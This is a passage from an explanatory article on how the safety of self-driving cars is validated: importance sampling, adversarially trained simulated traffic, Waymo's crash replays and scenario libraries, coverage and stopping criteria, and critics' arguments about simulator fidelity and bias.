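Importance sampling makes dangerous events common in the simulator and then corrects the results. Let p(x) be the chance that scenario x occurs in real driving, and let I(x) be 1 if the car fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. The real failure rate is the sum over all scenarios:

μ = Σ I(x) p(x)

Testers then choose another distribution, q(x), in which dangerous scenarios are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

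μ = Σ I(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

This is the average of I(x) × p(x)/q(x) when the scenarios come from q. Testers can therefore run n scenarios from q and estimate the real rate as

μ ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The weight w is called the likelihood ratio. If testers make a scenario 1,000 times more common than it really is, each failure in it counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method works only if every scenario in which the car could fail on the road has a nonzero probability under q.

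In the earlier invented example, cut-ins made up 2% of real scenarios, and the software failed in one in 1,000 of them and one in 100,000 of the others. If half the test runs are cut-ins, each cut-in failure gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each other failure gets a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. In a million runs, the 500 cut-in failures then count as 20 and the five others count as 9.8. The total of 29.8 per million matches the true rate of about 3 per 100,000.

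This corrects the rate but saves little work. A third of the real failures happen outside cut-ins, where the test now has only five failures, each with a large weight. The estimate is about as precise as one from 1.5 million ordinary runs, and even the best split of runs between cut-ins and other situations would only halve the work.

Testers can save many more runs if they know more exactly where the software fails. Suppose it crashes only in very close cut-ins, which make up one in 100,000 scenarios, and that it crashes in a tenth of those. The true rate is one crash per million scenarios, so testers would need 100 million ordinary runs to see about 100 crashes. If half the runs are close cut-ins, they need only 2,000. Each crash then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, and the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.00002/2,000, or one in a million. This estimate is about as precise as the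 one from ordinary runs, with 50,000 times fewer runs.

Testers first have to find the dangerous scenarios. Arief and colleagues train a neural network on an initial batch of runs to recognise these scenarios, then search for the ones most likely to occur and draw further tests from around them. They report needing 43 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach a 10% relative error. For a traffic-sign classifier, they report needing more than 600 times fewer.

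### Training traffic to cause crashes

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to longer drives through busy traffic. They based the simulated traffic on recordings of human driving from two University of Michigan research programmes. Most of the time, every vehicle follows the driving patterns in the recordings. When a crash could soon happen, a neural network sets the chance that the most dangerous nearby vehicle will make a hostile move, such as cutting in.

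The weight for a whole drive is the product of the likelihood ratios at each step. Steps where the network doesn't change the traffic's behavior have a ratio of 1. If a human driver has a one in 10,000 chance of cutting in at some moment and the network raises this to one in ten, that cut-in multiplies the weight by 0.001. A crash that needs two such moves counts as about a millionth of a crash.

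Feng and colleagues trained the network with what they call dense reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, but here almost no actions lead to a crash, so almost none earn a reward. The dense version removes the moments that aren't safety-critical from the training data and joins up the rest. In a simpler experiment, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

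For the main experiments, Feng and colleagues rewarded the network for making the crash-rate estimate more precise. They collected its training data with a fixed strategy that gave a hostile move a 1% chance at critical moments. To justify the fixed strategy, they also tried collecting data with the network's own current strategy, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. If a network stops using a manoeuvre, it can't learn that the manoeuvre causes crashes.

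They then compared how many runs each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

| Test | Runs in ordinary simulated traffic | Runs with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m on a two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 25 km on a three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| A German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
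| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

To check the first result, they ran 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic and 3.15 million with the trained traffic. The published rates imply about 37 crashes in ordinary traffic and about 10,000 in trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, as did the results for different types of crash. But with only 37 crashes, the rate for ordinary traffic has a margin of error of about 32% at 95% confidence, so this check could not have detected a moderate bias.

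The track tests used a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving program, on a 4-kilometre highway loop and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town. The road surface, steering and braking were real, but all the surrounding traffic was virtual. A simulator sent the virtual vehicles' positions to the car by radio, so its cameras and lidar did not have to detect them. The tests therefore show how the software responded to vehicles whose positions it had been given.

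The largest speed-ups also come from these track tests, for which Feng and colleagues used a simpler traffic model because their more realistic one would still have required about 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. Nobody drove the 25 million and 21 million ordinary laps in the comparison. The thousand-fold speed-ups in pure simulation are better evidence for the method.

### When the frequencies are wrong

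The weights give the correct failure rate only if testers know how often each event occurs in real driving. If drivers in a new city make very close cut-ins three times as often as testers assumed, the software in the earlier example would crash three times per million scenarios, but the simulation would still give a rate of one per million. Errors also multiply over a long drive. If a crash requires three hostile moves and testers underestimate the chance of each by half, they underestimate the chance of the sequence by a factor of eight.

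The developers of these methods know about the problem. Liu and Feng note that dangerous behaviour may have a probability of around one in a million, so even a small absolute error in a traffic model can matter a great deal. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because on average they match the results in ordinary simulated traffic. Their experiments do not test their assumption that this traffic represents the real world.

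Developers can measure some of these frequencies on the road. In the invented example, close cut-ins are ten times as common as crashes, so measuring their frequency to the same precision takes a tenth of the driving. A fleet that covers millions of miles a week can measure the frequency of many kinds of event, but this works less well for the rarest events, where simulation is most useful.

Wrong frequencies also matter less when developers compare two versions of the same software. If both versions crash only in close cut-ins, an error in the frequency of cut-ins changes both crash rates by the same factor, and their ratio remains correct. The objection is therefore much stronger against "one crash per million scenarios" than against "half as many crashes as the old version". But if the new version is better in cut-ins and worse near cyclists, developers need to know how often each situation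 occurs to decide which version is safer.

Testers can also misjudge how the car's software will behave. Many methods identify dangerous moments using a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in for the tested software. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the crash rate may come out too low if the real software fails in situations that the stand-in handles safely. Suppose one such failure occurs once in a million real drives, but only once in ten million test runs. A test of 100,000 runs would miss it 99% of the time. Yang and colleagues combine several stand-ins and adjust the mix as results from the real software arrive.

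### Re-running fatal crashes

Waymo took a different approach in 2021 by starting with real fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues identified all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, which was part of the area where Waymo ran its driverless taxi service. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) presented the results to the public as "encouraging".

The researchers obtained usable records for 92 crashes and dropped one because the road had changed. They excluded motorcycles, heavy vehicles and other road users that Waymo's car could not reasonably replace, as well as crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes. They could replace either driver in some of these, so they had 91 roles to simulate. In 52 of the roles, Waymo's software replaced the driver whose unexpected move started the conflict, and in 39 the driver who had to respond.

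An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing why Waymo wanted the reconstructions. Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so simply putting it in place of a speeding driver could have made the two vehicles miss each other. The researchers therefore timed its approach so that the vehicles would still collide if neither reacted, and then let the software drive. They ran each simulation five times and reported the worst result.

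When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided all 52 crashes. It stopped at red lights, stayed in its lane and waited for a safe gap before turning. This doesn't show what errors of its own the software might make. Scanlon and colleagues point out that an automated car may cause crashes in ways that human drivers don't.

In the 39 responding roles, the software avoided 32 crashes (82%) and reduced the risk of serious injury in four. In the other three, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind, much as in the original crash. The software avoided 20 of the 32 crashes without hard braking or swerving. With only 39 cases, a 95% interval for the share avoided runs from about 67% to 91%, even if the simulations were perfectly accurate.

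The simulations made some things harder for Waymo's software and others easier. The other vehicle never tried to avoid the crash, although real drivers often brake. But the reconstructions left out most of the surrounding traffic, which could have blocked the car's view or its escape route. The simulated sensors also always performed at their typical level. The software avoided some crashes so narrowly that slightly different speeds or positions could have changed the result.

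Waymo's later road record shows a pattern similar to the simulations, in which the responding software avoided 17 of 21 intersection crashes but none of the three rear-end crashes. On the road, the reduction in injury crashes is much larger at intersections (96%) than for front-to-rear crashes (48%). This offers some support for the simulations, although the road figures cover less severe crashes and later software.

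The original study compared Waymo's software only with drivers who had been in fatal crashes, some of whom may have been drunk or distracted. A follow-up, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, added a model of a sober driver who always watches the road. The model behaved the same way as the software until the conflict began, so that the comparison measured only how well each avoided the crash.

### What the mileage totals suggest

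Developers generally present simulation as one kind of evidence among several. Scanlon and colleagues say no single method is enough to show that an automated car is safe, and that re-running human crashes doesn't cover every conflict it may face. Waymo combines simulation with track tests, hazard analysis and a gradual release that begins with trained operators in the cars, and says that nothing replaces driverless experience. Waabi, which is developing self-driving trucks, has published a score for its simulator's realism.

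Headlines about billions of miles suggest a stronger claim, that simulation can replace road driving. Waymo had announced 10 billion simulated miles by 2019, but reported only 6.1 million miles of public road driving for that year. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion road miles, so Waymo's total would be enough if simulated miles counted as road miles. But RAND's formula requires each simulated mile to carry the same risk as a real one, and a large number of simulated miles doesn't show that they do.

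Even within the same simulator, more miles don't necessarily mean better evidence. In the 400-metre highway test by Feng and colleagues, the 190 million ordinary runs would cover about 47 million miles. Runs with the trained traffic gave the same precision in about 23,000 miles. A developer that switched to the better method could therefore report 2,000 times fewer miles and estimate its crash rate just as precisely.

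## The case for scenario libraries, and where it stops

Many engineers think miles are the wrong measure of a test. Most miles are uneventful, so driving more of them mainly repeats situations the software already handles. These engineers prefer a scenario library, a catalogue of situations a car should be able to handle, and judge a test by what the catalogue contains. PEGASUS, a German research project on automated motorway driving, developed such a method because testing by distance was impractical, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

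### How engineers build a library

ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO 34502, 2022) describes the process for motorways and other limited-access roads. Engineers first state what the tests should show and when testing can end. They then define the range of situations the car could meet and look for risk factors, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. A scenario with at least one risk factor is "critical". It is "hazardous" if harm would follow unless someone or something other than the driving system prevented it. A close cut-in is therefore critical for every car, but hazardous only for a car that can't handle it by itself. The engineers turn the critical scenarios into concrete tests, run them and evaluate the results.

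Waymo has described a library for city streets, where traffic is more varied than on a motorway. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company tests conflicts that another road user starts, for example by running a red light. The engineers begin with a simple set of terms for road users, their starting and end points, their manoeuvres, and the traffic signals. They combine these terms systematically and discard combinations that can't lead to a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. They also add conditions that make a scenario harder, such as low sun, a steep hill or an obstructed view.

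The engineers then check the list against American crash databases to make sure it includes every known type of crash. Police reports contain little detail about how the vehicles moved before the crash, so the engineers take speeds and accelerations from dashcams, studies that film ordinary drivers, and Waymo's own recordings.

Turning a description into a test also takes judgement. For a car pulling out of a driveway, the engineers put Waymo's car in the nearest lane, where the conflict will happen. They vary the speeds and the time to collision but not whether the road has three lanes or five, since the outcome would probably be the same. They may also add parked cars that hide the driveway or traffic that blocks the escape route. Each set of exact values becomes one test. Usually, a crew acts out the scene on a closed track while a Waymo car records it, and the simulator uses the recording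 to test new software. Engineers can change the other car's speed or position in the recording to make the conflict more urgent. If a scene is too dangerous to stage, they create it entirely on a computer.

When Waymo prepared to launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it started with its scenario library for suburban Chandler and looked for gaps. Its cars were 50 times more likely to encounter groups of more than 20 pedestrians in San Francisco than in Chandler, so the engineers added scenes in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd. They also added one in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

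### Waymo's pass mark

The library for the two cities contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo divided them into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user, and compared its software with the kind of attentive-driver model it had used in its follow-up study of fatal crashes. The software passed the test, which required it to have no more collisions than the model in each group, and no more crashes likely to cause serious injury. A crash between two vehicles met that description if the predicted chance of serious injury was at least 5%. The threshold for a child on foot was 1.5%.

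Waymo's driver model is a demanding standard in some ways. Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best result, although a real driver has to choose one. Waymo also gives the model a faster reaction time in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists. But Waymo chose the tests, the model and the reaction times itself.

The engineers also chose scenarios by difficulty. If the model always avoids a crash, or never does, the test can't separate good drivers from bad ones. So the engineers added scenarios to a group until models with different reaction times got significantly different results. This makes the comparison more sensitive, but it means the mix of tests doesn't reflect how often each conflict occurs on the road.

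The test doesn't estimate the risk that Waymo's car brakes for one road user and another vehicle, uninvolved in the original conflict, then hits Waymo's car. This is a significant gap because front-to-rear crashes are common in Waymo's road record.

Waymo also checked whether the library was complete. Its engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each based on a moment when a test driver had taken over from the software during a conflict that another road user had started. The library did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not anticipated. Waymo added the missing scenarios.

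Kusano and colleagues conclude that the library covered most conflicts and that it converges on a representative set as testing continues. The review supports the first claim. To support the second, Waymo would need a series of reviews in which the share of new conflicts keeps falling.

### Why full coverage leaves the risk unknown

Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches with older methods of testing software. Driving miles is like random testing, because the car meets situations as often as they occur in its operational profile. Using a scenario library is like partition testing, in which engineers divide all possible inputs into classes and test at least one from each. Coverage measures how much of the range of inputs they have tested.

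The overall failure rate depends on how often the software fails in each class of scenario and how common that class is in real driving. Tests within a class can measure only how often the software fails there.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a library divides driving into three classes. The developer has tested the full range of every class, so its coverage score is 100%, and it even knows the exact failure rate within each one. The same software then goes into service in three places:

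| Class of scenario | Failures per million in this class | Share on a motorway | Share in a suburb | Share in a city centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 1 | 96% | 98.9% | 93% |
| Cut-ins | 100 | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars | 10,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 2% |
| **Failures per million scenarios overall** | | **5** | **12** | **206** |

In the city centre, the overall rate is about 40 times higher than on the motorway, and nearly all the failures involve pedestrians. If the developer didn't know how often each scenario occurred, it could say only that the overall rate was between 1 and 10,000 failures per million. Similarly, a library of situations that trigger value drift in AI agents wouldn't give researchers an overall rate of drift unless they knew how often agents encountered each situation.

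Developers also rarely know the failure rate within each class that precisely. Waymo's groups average about 370 scenarios. If the software passed 370 tests drawn at random from real conflicts of one type, testers could be 95% confident only that its failure rate on that type is below about 0.8%.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes getting the missing frequencies from vehicles that continuously upload driving data. Engineers would multiply each scenario's frequency by its chance of a crash and the severity of that crash, then add up the results. The total would estimate risk only for the situations in the library. If a quarter of dangerous conflicts are missing, as in Waymo's review, the total leaves out their risk.

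### Which method leaves the safer car

A library might still make a car safer than random driving would, by helping engineers find more faults. Zhao and colleagues test this idea with a simple model, adapted from earlier work on software. A car has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of real scenarios. If any test triggers the fault, the engineers repair it completely. If all t tests miss it, the failure rate stays at q. With random driving, the expected failure rate after testing is

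q(1 − q)ᵗ

The result for a library depends on where the fault occurs. Some faults, such as a failure to recognise an object, can appear in many classes of scenario. If each library test has the same chance d of triggering the fault, the expected failure rate is q(1 − d)ᵗ. Testing with the library therefore produces the safer car if d is greater than q, that is, if its tests are more likely than ordinary driving to trigger the fault.

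Other faults occur in only one class. Suppose that the testers divide their tests equally among n classes, and that their tests within the faulty class are no better at triggering the fault than real scenarios of that class. The library then does better if the class makes up less than 1/n of real driving, because the testers give it more attention than it would get on the road. If the class makes up more than 1/n, random driving does better, because the library spends too many tests elsewhere. (One sentence in the paper names the library as the winner in this case too, but the formulas favour random driving.)

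For example, suppose a fault causes one failure in every 10,000 real scenarios, all within one of 100 scenario classes. With 10,000 tests, random driving has a 37% chance of missing the fault. A library that divides the same number of tests equally among the classes runs 100 on the faulty class. If that class makes up 0.1% of driving, the fault affects one in ten of its scenarios, and the library has only a 0.003% chance of missing it. If the class makes up 10% of driving, the fault affects one in 1,000 of its scenarios, and the library's chance of missing it rises to 90%.

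In the model, a library with 35 groups, like Waymo's, is better than random driving at finding faults that occur only in a class of situations making up less than about 3% of driving. Urgent conflicts are much rarer than that, so a library is the better way to find faults in how a car handles them. Random driving is better for faults that occur only in a common class, such as following another car in traffic.

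The model shows that neither method always wins, but it is too simple to be used to choose between them for a real car. Real software has many faults, and repairs can fail or introduce new ones. Developers also don't have to divide their tests equally. They can run more tests on the classes where they expect trouble, which helps if they are right.

Counting the faults that each method finds isn't enough to compare them, because some faults hardly ever cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Engineers would have to repair 1,000 of these to prevent as many failures as repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years. A library of unusual situations could reveal many such bugs, and fixing them could leave the car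 almost as unreliable as before.

This argument is weaker if the failures are deadly. A fault that killed someone once in five thousand years, or about 44 million hours, would use up nearly a quarter of the European Commission's indicative limit of one death in ten million hours, and five such faults would exceed it. A developer has good reason to look for rare but fatal faults, as long as it doesn't treat the number of faults it finds as a measure of safety.

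### Measuring coverage

Coverage can refer to the tests or to the catalogue. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. One estimates how much of the operational design domain a set of recorded scenarios covers, and the other how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue's categories. Waymo's review was similar to the second, since it showed that 75% of the simulated collisions were already in the library.

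Sorting large amounts of driving into categories is expensive if people have to watch it all. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) automates the work, using 95 types of conflict from an American study of everyday driving. People label a small number of scenes, each about ten seconds long. Those labels are used to train a large model that interprets images and text, and the large model's labels are used to train a much smaller one, which works from data that the car's own software has already computed. Developers can use the small model to see which conflicts are scarce in their recordings, but it can't identify a type of conflict that nobody has defined.

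A higher coverage score doesn't necessarily mean better tests. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) simulated pedestrians on a 99-metre stretch of road to produce near misses that the car could still avoid. Each test ended when one occurred. When there were few pedestrians, those with better decision-making produced more of these near misses but covered fewer situations, because the tests ended sooner. Franco-Vivo also ignored whether the car passed or failed, since the study was about the pedestrians' behaviour. That is reasonable for measuring coverage, but a safe car and a dangerous one could get the same score.

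Coverage also depends on what engineers can infer from each test. They can't try every closing speed and every gap, so they test examples and assume the software will behave similarly in the cases between them. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, identify two such assumptions. The first is that software that passes a difficult test will also pass easier versions of it. The second is that software that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it if it started from any point along the way. These assumptions didn't hold for most of the eight openly available driving programs they tested. A program might brake for a car that cuts in eight metres ahead but crash trying to swerve around one that cuts in at twelve. Engineers could then add more tests and still learn little about the cases between them.

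These results come from open programs. Commercial software may behave more consistently, but a developer who relies on representative examples would have to show that it does.

### When to stop testing

If engineers can't test everything, they need a rule for when they have done enough. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes one approach by Hauer and colleagues. Engineers assume that one more category exists, assign it a probability, and calculate how many scenarios they must record to be reasonably sure of seeing every category. To be 95% sure of seeing a category that occurs once in 100,000 scenarios, they must record about 300,000.

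The arithmetic is the same as in RAND's calculation for miles without a death, but engineers here have to guess how common a situation is before anyone has seen it.

ISO 21448, a standard on dangers that arise even when a car's equipment works as designed, contains a stopping rule for road tests. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), testers can stop after driving a set distance without a hazardous event. The rule uses essentially RAND's formula, with the highest acceptable rate of such events in place of the human death rate. It is valid only if the test routes cover the relevant situations well enough, so testers still have to argue that theirs do.

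In practice, companies combine several criteria. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. They described using requirements set in advance, coverage scores and their own experience, and some said time and resources also affected how much they tested. One described releasing a system in stages with mileage targets, so even companies that use scenarios may return to miles when deciding on a release.

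None of the nine practitioners reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts, but if a method were in general use, someone would probably have mentioned it.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing research with feedback from industry, included only one study on the completeness of testing. That study's method collects real examples of a driving skill, such as changing lanes, learns how their parameters vary together, and generates plausible variations. Practitioners considered it highly relevant but still saw setting a coverage target as a major challenge.

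### Libraries for finding faults and comparing versions

Waymo avoids some of these objections by claiming less for its library. Kusano and colleagues want to check that the software can handle each type of conflict it might reasonably face. They state that they don't weight scenarios by frequency and aren't trying to estimate a crash rate. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) likewise presents the programme as one of several kinds of scenario testing. Waymo also runs new software through large amounts of recorded driving to find failures that nobody has listed.

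Much academic research has similar aims. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies and found that 87 identified or generated unusual, high-risk situations. How often such situations occur matters less for this purpose, although it helps in deciding which faults to repair first.

Developers also use a fixed library to compare versions of the software. Some other methods choose each new test based on the weaknesses found so far. This can reveal unexpected failures, but it makes versions harder to compare because they may face different tests. With a fixed library, engineers may keep adjusting the software until it passes the familiar tests, so that its score improves more than its driving does.

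Even a fair comparison can be hard to interpret. In one of Waymo's groups of pedestrian scenarios, a new software version had more simulated collisions than the old one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the software still met the pass mark. The engineers had to look beyond the number of collisions to decide whether the change was acceptable.

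Requiring a pass in every group prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with pedestrians. But within a group, every scenario counts equally, no matter how common it is on the road. So a new version would score better if it avoided ten collisions with pedestrians who jump from trucks but caused five with pedestrians who step off the kerb, even though people step off kerbs far more often.

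## The critics' case that a simulated mile needs its own evidence

Developers run most of their test miles and many of their library scenarios in a simulator. If the simulator models tyre grip or other drivers' reactions incorrectly, running more miles and scenarios only repeats the error. Critics therefore want developers to show that simulated results match results on the road before anyone counts them as evidence of safety.

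Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the French laboratory Verimag, notes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that manufacturers often cite their simulated mileage. He says the figure has "no technical value" until someone explains how simulated miles correspond to real ones. He also worked on the study of eight open driving programs, most of which could pass a hard test and fail an easier version of it.

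Sifakis starts from ordinary software, where engineers can check that their tests have run every line of code and every branch. A neural network has no equivalent lines or branches to check, so tests can find faults but can't show that none remain. Engineers have to cover situations instead, combining every kind of road layout with every way the surrounding traffic might move. He argues that random driving won't achieve this, even over a very large number of simulated miles. He wants developers to choose scenarios using statistics from real traffic, and to show that the simulation includes the range of roads, traffic and weather the car will meet.

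"No technical value" is too strong if it covers every use of simulation. A simulated mile can expose a fault, and two versions of the software can be compared in an imperfect simulator. Sifakis's complaint is about mileage as proof that a car is safe enough. But his own standard is one that he thinks nobody can meet at present, since he says engineers have no good coverage criteria for driving. He also wants failure rates of around one in 100 million hours for safety-critical tasks, and considers that impossible with today's AI components. (He thinks language models are harder still to test, because people have to interpret whether an answer is acceptable.)

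### Hazards that nobody listed

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, says in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. Engineers call this problem the long tail. There are a huge number of hazards, each so rare that nobody has listed it, but together they occur quite often.

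Two hypothetical cities show why the long tail of rare hazards matters. The first has 100 kinds of hazard, and a fleet meets each kind once per million miles on average. The second has 10,000 kinds, and the fleet meets each once per 100 million miles on average. In both cities, the fleet meets a hazard every 10,000 miles on average. After 10 million miles in the first city, it has almost certainly met all 100 kinds, and the developer can fix whatever went wrong. The same distance in the second city reveals only about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. Even after 100 million miles there, about 3,700 kinds remain unseen, and the fleet still meets a new one about every 27,000 miles.

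Simulated driving speeds this up only if the simulator produces hazards the developer doesn't already know about. Engineers can write a scenario about a mattress falling off a truck because they have thought of it. A generative simulator such as Waymo's might produce things nobody asked for, but the developer then has to judge whether they resemble anything that happens on a road. Koopman objects that this is "AI talking to AI" and asks where the ground truth is.

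An unlisted hazard doesn't always cause a crash, though. A car that slows down for any object it can't identify will handle many hazards that never appeared in its tests. The long tail means that a developer can't list every hazard, but the remaining risk depends on how well the software handles the unlisted ones.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the American road safety regulator, objects to developers using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. For example, if a model learns from videos that show few pedestrians at night, it will generate night streets that are too empty, and checking it against more videos from the same collection won't reveal the problem. Cummings told Axios that the practice will lead to deaths, and that developers can only know whether a world model is good enough by testing more than they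 do now.

Waymo answered by pointing to its road record. That record is evidence about the cars, but it doesn't show how much the simulator contributed, because Waymo also tested them on tracks and public roads. Still, if the simulator had been badly misleading about common situations, the record would probably be worse.

Waymo partly agrees with its critics in the last of the ten lessons it published in August 2026, headed "There is no substitute for fully autonomous experience". The company says that a developer can run billions of miles in simulation or with human supervision, but a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving. The passage is aimed mainly at rivals who hope to turn a driver-assistance system into a driverless one. It is about how a system improves, so it doesn't settle how much a simulated mile is worth as evidence. But Waymo also concedes that simulations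 "might unconsciously smooth over" new situations. In effect, it is admitting that its simulator has a bias of unknown size.

### The error that more simulation cannot remove

Zhao and colleagues put the objection into mathematical form in their paper on scenario-based testing. Let r be the car's true failure rate on the road and s its true failure rate in the simulator. Nobody knows either number, so testers estimate them from a limited number of runs. If r̂ and ŝ are the estimates, the gap between them has three parts:

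ŝ − r̂ = (ŝ − s) + (s − r) + (r − r̂)

The term ŝ − s is the sampling error in the simulator, which arises because testers ran a limited number of simulated scenarios. The term r − r̂ is the sampling error on the road. Both tend to shrink roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs halve the error. The middle term, s − r, is the simulator bias, which stays the same until someone improves the simulator.

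Running 100 times as many simulated miles therefore cuts the simulated sampling error to a tenth but does not change the rest of the gap. Once that error is small, further simulated miles barely narrow the gap.

Zhao and colleagues use this to define a measure of fidelity. A simulator passes if

P(|ŝ − r̂| < ε) > 1 − α

where ε is the largest gap that the testers will tolerate and α is the risk they accept of a larger one. Other researchers measure fidelity by comparing individual simulated images with real ones, or the software's responses to matching inputs, or the overall statistics of two data sets. This measure asks only whether the simulator leads to the same failure rate as the road.

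Their worked example uses invented figures and counts near misses as failures. The testers drive 500 scenarios on the road and see 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. They want the simulated rate to be within two percentage points of the road rate, with 95% confidence. They see 45 near misses in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, a rate of 2.25%.

The gap is 1.15 points. The standard error is √(0.034 × 0.966 / 500), or 0.81 points, for the road estimate and 0.33 points for the simulated estimate. The combined standard error is √(0.81² + 0.33²), or about 0.88 points. If the gap is treated as normally distributed with this spread, there is an 83% chance that it is below two points, so the simulator fails.

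| Simulator | Near misses | Simulated rate | Chance that the gap is under two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Original, with twice as many runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved | 58 in 2,000 | 2.90% | Just over 95% |

Doubling the runs helped, partly because the simulated rate happened to be closer to the real one. But if the simulator's true rate is 2.55%, even infinitely many runs would raise the figure only to about 92%, because the road sample would still be small and the bias would remain. To raise it further, the testers would have to change the simulator or drive more on the road.

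The measure also puts the burden of proof on the developer. A conventional significance test would not have flagged the original simulator, because a gap of 1.3 standard errors could easily be chance. But with so little data, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

After the improved simulator passes, the testers run 50,000 scenarios in it and see 1,415 near misses, a rate of 2.83% with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval applies only to s, the rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5.0%. Quoting the narrow interval as the car's near-miss rate on the road would ignore the possible bias, which the test had only limited to about two points.

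In this example all three simulated rates are lower than the real one. The measure makes no distinction between rates that are too low and rates that are too high, but Zhao and colleagues point out that developers may be able to tolerate simulated failures that never happen on the road, whereas a hazard missing from the simulation can be catastrophic. They suggest a future version that distinguishes the two. They also warn that matching rates can hide different failures. A simulator that produces too many failures with cut-ins and too few with pedestrians could give the correct total and lead engineers to fix the wrong things.

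### A clean road sample can approve a bad simulator

Near misses in this example are common enough to count. Crashes are much rarer, and Zhao and colleagues warn that when failures are this rare, a small road sample will usually contain none. A simulator that also misses them will match that sample perfectly.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a car crashes once in 10,000 road scenarios because its sensors fail to pick out dark-clothed cyclists in rain. A road test of 500 scenarios has a 95% chance of containing no crash. The simulator doesn't model rain on the sensors, so the car never crashes there either. Both estimates of the crash rate are then zero, so the simulator seems to have passed. The developer runs 50,000 simulated scenarios without a crash and concludes, with 95% confidence, that the car crashes less than six times in 100,000 scenarios. The true figure is ten. After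 a million clean runs, the developer would be just as confident of a limit of 0.3 in 100,000, which is more than 30 times too low.

A fixed tolerance doesn't help here. If a car crashes in fewer than 2% of scenarios, a simulator that never produces a crash is still within two percentage points of the true rate. Testers would have to set the tolerance in proportion to the failure rate, and they would need enough real failures to measure that rate. To know from road data alone whether a simulated death rate is right to within 20%, they would have to know the real death rate that precisely, which by Kalra and Paddock's calculation takes 8.8 billion miles of the driving that simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

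Developers can instead check the simulator against more frequent events, such as near misses or hard braking, and assume that its accuracy carries over to crashes. That assumption may be reasonable for the timing of a cut-in, but it is less safe for physics that matters only during or just before a crash, such as how a loaded car behaves under full braking on a wet bend.

Zhao and colleagues say that the proof must also draw on other evidence, including the quality of the simulator's physical models and the engineering behind it. They would combine this evidence with the test results in a Bayesian argument, but they leave the details to future work. The argument, like the conservative Bayesian method for road tests, would depend on how well the developer could justify its initial confidence. They regard their fidelity test as more useful for rejecting simulators, because a failure is a good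 sign that the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample is unrepresentative, while a pass proves much less.

### Waabi's realism score

The developers' best reply is to measure the simulator's realism directly, without waiting for failures. The best-known example is from March 2025, when Waabi announced that its simulator, Waabi World, had reached a realism score of 99.7%.

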